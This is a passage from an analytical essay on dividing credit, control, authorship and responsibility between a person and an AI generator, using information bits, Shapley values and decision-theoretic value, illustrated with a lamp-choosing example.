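But the customer's Shapley value depends on what we assume he would have done alone. If he would have looked through 1,000 random designs instead of two, he would average 10.8 bits without the generator, and his Shapley value would rise to 9.4, about half the credit. It also depends on which contributions we count as his. If he wrote the specification, and the generator could do no better than chance without it, treating the specification and the pick as one contribution gives him 9.6 bits.

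Sempere (2020), in *shapley values ii*, outlines an impossibility theorem for dividing credit, similar to Arrow's theorem about voting, and concludes that every method is unsatisfactory in some way. In some cases we can avoid the dispute about order by measuring both contributions against a single target, as we did when adding search bits to selection bits. If the target is the best lamp, the customer doubles the probability of getting it whether we count him first or second, so he gets 1 of the 20 bits. But if the target is any lamp in the better half, he gets 0.58 bits when counted first and none when counted second.

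Even when people agree on how to divide the credit, their shares may be the wrong guide to a decision. Sempere considers Shapley values in light of the philosopher Derek Parfit's criticisms of moral arithmetic. In one of Parfit's cases, four people can together save a hundred trapped miners. You could be one of the four, or you could save ten other people elsewhere while a fifth volunteer takes your place. Your equal share of the miners would be 25 lives, but going elsewhere saves ten more people in total. A shop deciding whether to let customers choose should likewise compare the results with and without their choices. In the two-lamp example, dropping the customer's pick would lose 9.5 bits of average tail rank, whatever share of the credit he deserves.

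### Bits against value

A contribution of 1 bit can matter more than one of 16. Suppose a random lamp is worth £40 to the customer and one of the 16 best is worth £42, so the generator's 16 bits are worth £2. Now suppose that one of two lamps on the menu has a fault that will cause a £100,000 fire, and the customer can recognise it. Picking the safe lamp supplies only 1 bit, but it is worth about £50,000 more to him than tossing a coin. If the faulty lamp had instead been safe but worth £1 less than the other, the same 1 bit would have been worth 50p.

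*The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making* (2025) uses decision theory to measure how much information improves the expected result of a decision. For a person working with an AI, the relevant measure is the value their information adds to what the AI already has, which can be zero even when their information supplies bits.

Suppose the generator correctly identifies which of the two lamps is faulty 90 per cent of the time, and the customer does so 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors. The customer's opinion reduces the remaining uncertainty by about 0.10 bits. But whenever the two disagree, the generator is more likely to be right, so the customer's opinion never changes the best choice of lamp and has no value for this decision. If the customer were right 95 per cent of the time, following his opinion instead would cut the chance of a fire from 10 per cent to 5 per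 cent, which is worth £5,000.

### Control, authorship and responsibility

Supplying few bits doesn't necessarily mean that the customer has little control, because control doesn't always increase with the number of bits. For example, an inspector who vetoes one plan in a thousand and lets the rest through changes the distribution of plans by only 0.0014 bits, but that may be enough to stop every disaster.

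Supplying the maximum number of bits doesn't guarantee that a person has control. Suppose an AI shows a customer one attractive lamp and three hideous ones, and he takes the attractive one. A random pick would get that lamp one time in four, so he supplies the full 2 bits. But any other customer would have taken it too, and whoever chose the options could have decided the result in advance. To show that he has control, we need to know that the options differ in ways he cares about, that he can recognise the differences, and that he can refuse them all without getting something worse.

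Using this comparison to decide authorship assumes that the author is whoever supplied most of the information. Xie and colleagues' ratio of human information to total information is one way to measure who did, and the abstract posted by HKU Law (2026) presents it as a response to the difficulty of judging originality in AI-assisted work. But the ratio can't establish that the assumption is correct. Someone who pastes the results of 1,000 coin tosses into a prompt and asks for them back supplies 1,000 bits without writing anything in the usual sense, far more than someone who supplies the idea for a story in one sentence. A court or publisher has to decide which kinds of contribution count before anyone can usefully measure their size.

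Responsibility depends on what people knew and what they could have done. A hotel manager who knowingly picks a lamp that is likely to catch fire is responsible for the fire, even if an AI designed the lamp and his choice supplied only 2 bits. If he had no way of discovering the fault, he may bear little blame for the same choice. Shares of responsibility also needn't add up to 100 per cent. The manufacturer and the manager could each have prevented the fire, so holding the manufacturer fully to blame doesn't excuse the manager. If the AI supplied 89 per cent of the bits, it therefore doesn't follow that the person bears 11 per cent of the responsibility.

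### What a fair comparison must state

Anyone who publishes two figures such as 2 and 16 should state:

- whose ranking of the outcomes they use, and whether it is the same for both figures;
- what they compare each contribution with;
- whether they are following the probability of one target, and if so which, or averaging tail ranks;
- how many options the person saw, including rejected ones, and how much these differed;
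- whether they credit the prompt, specification and earlier feedback to the person or to the AI;
- how they divide what the two achieved only together, if they give percentages;
- how much better the outcome was in money, lives or whatever else is at stake, if they claim that one contribution mattered more.
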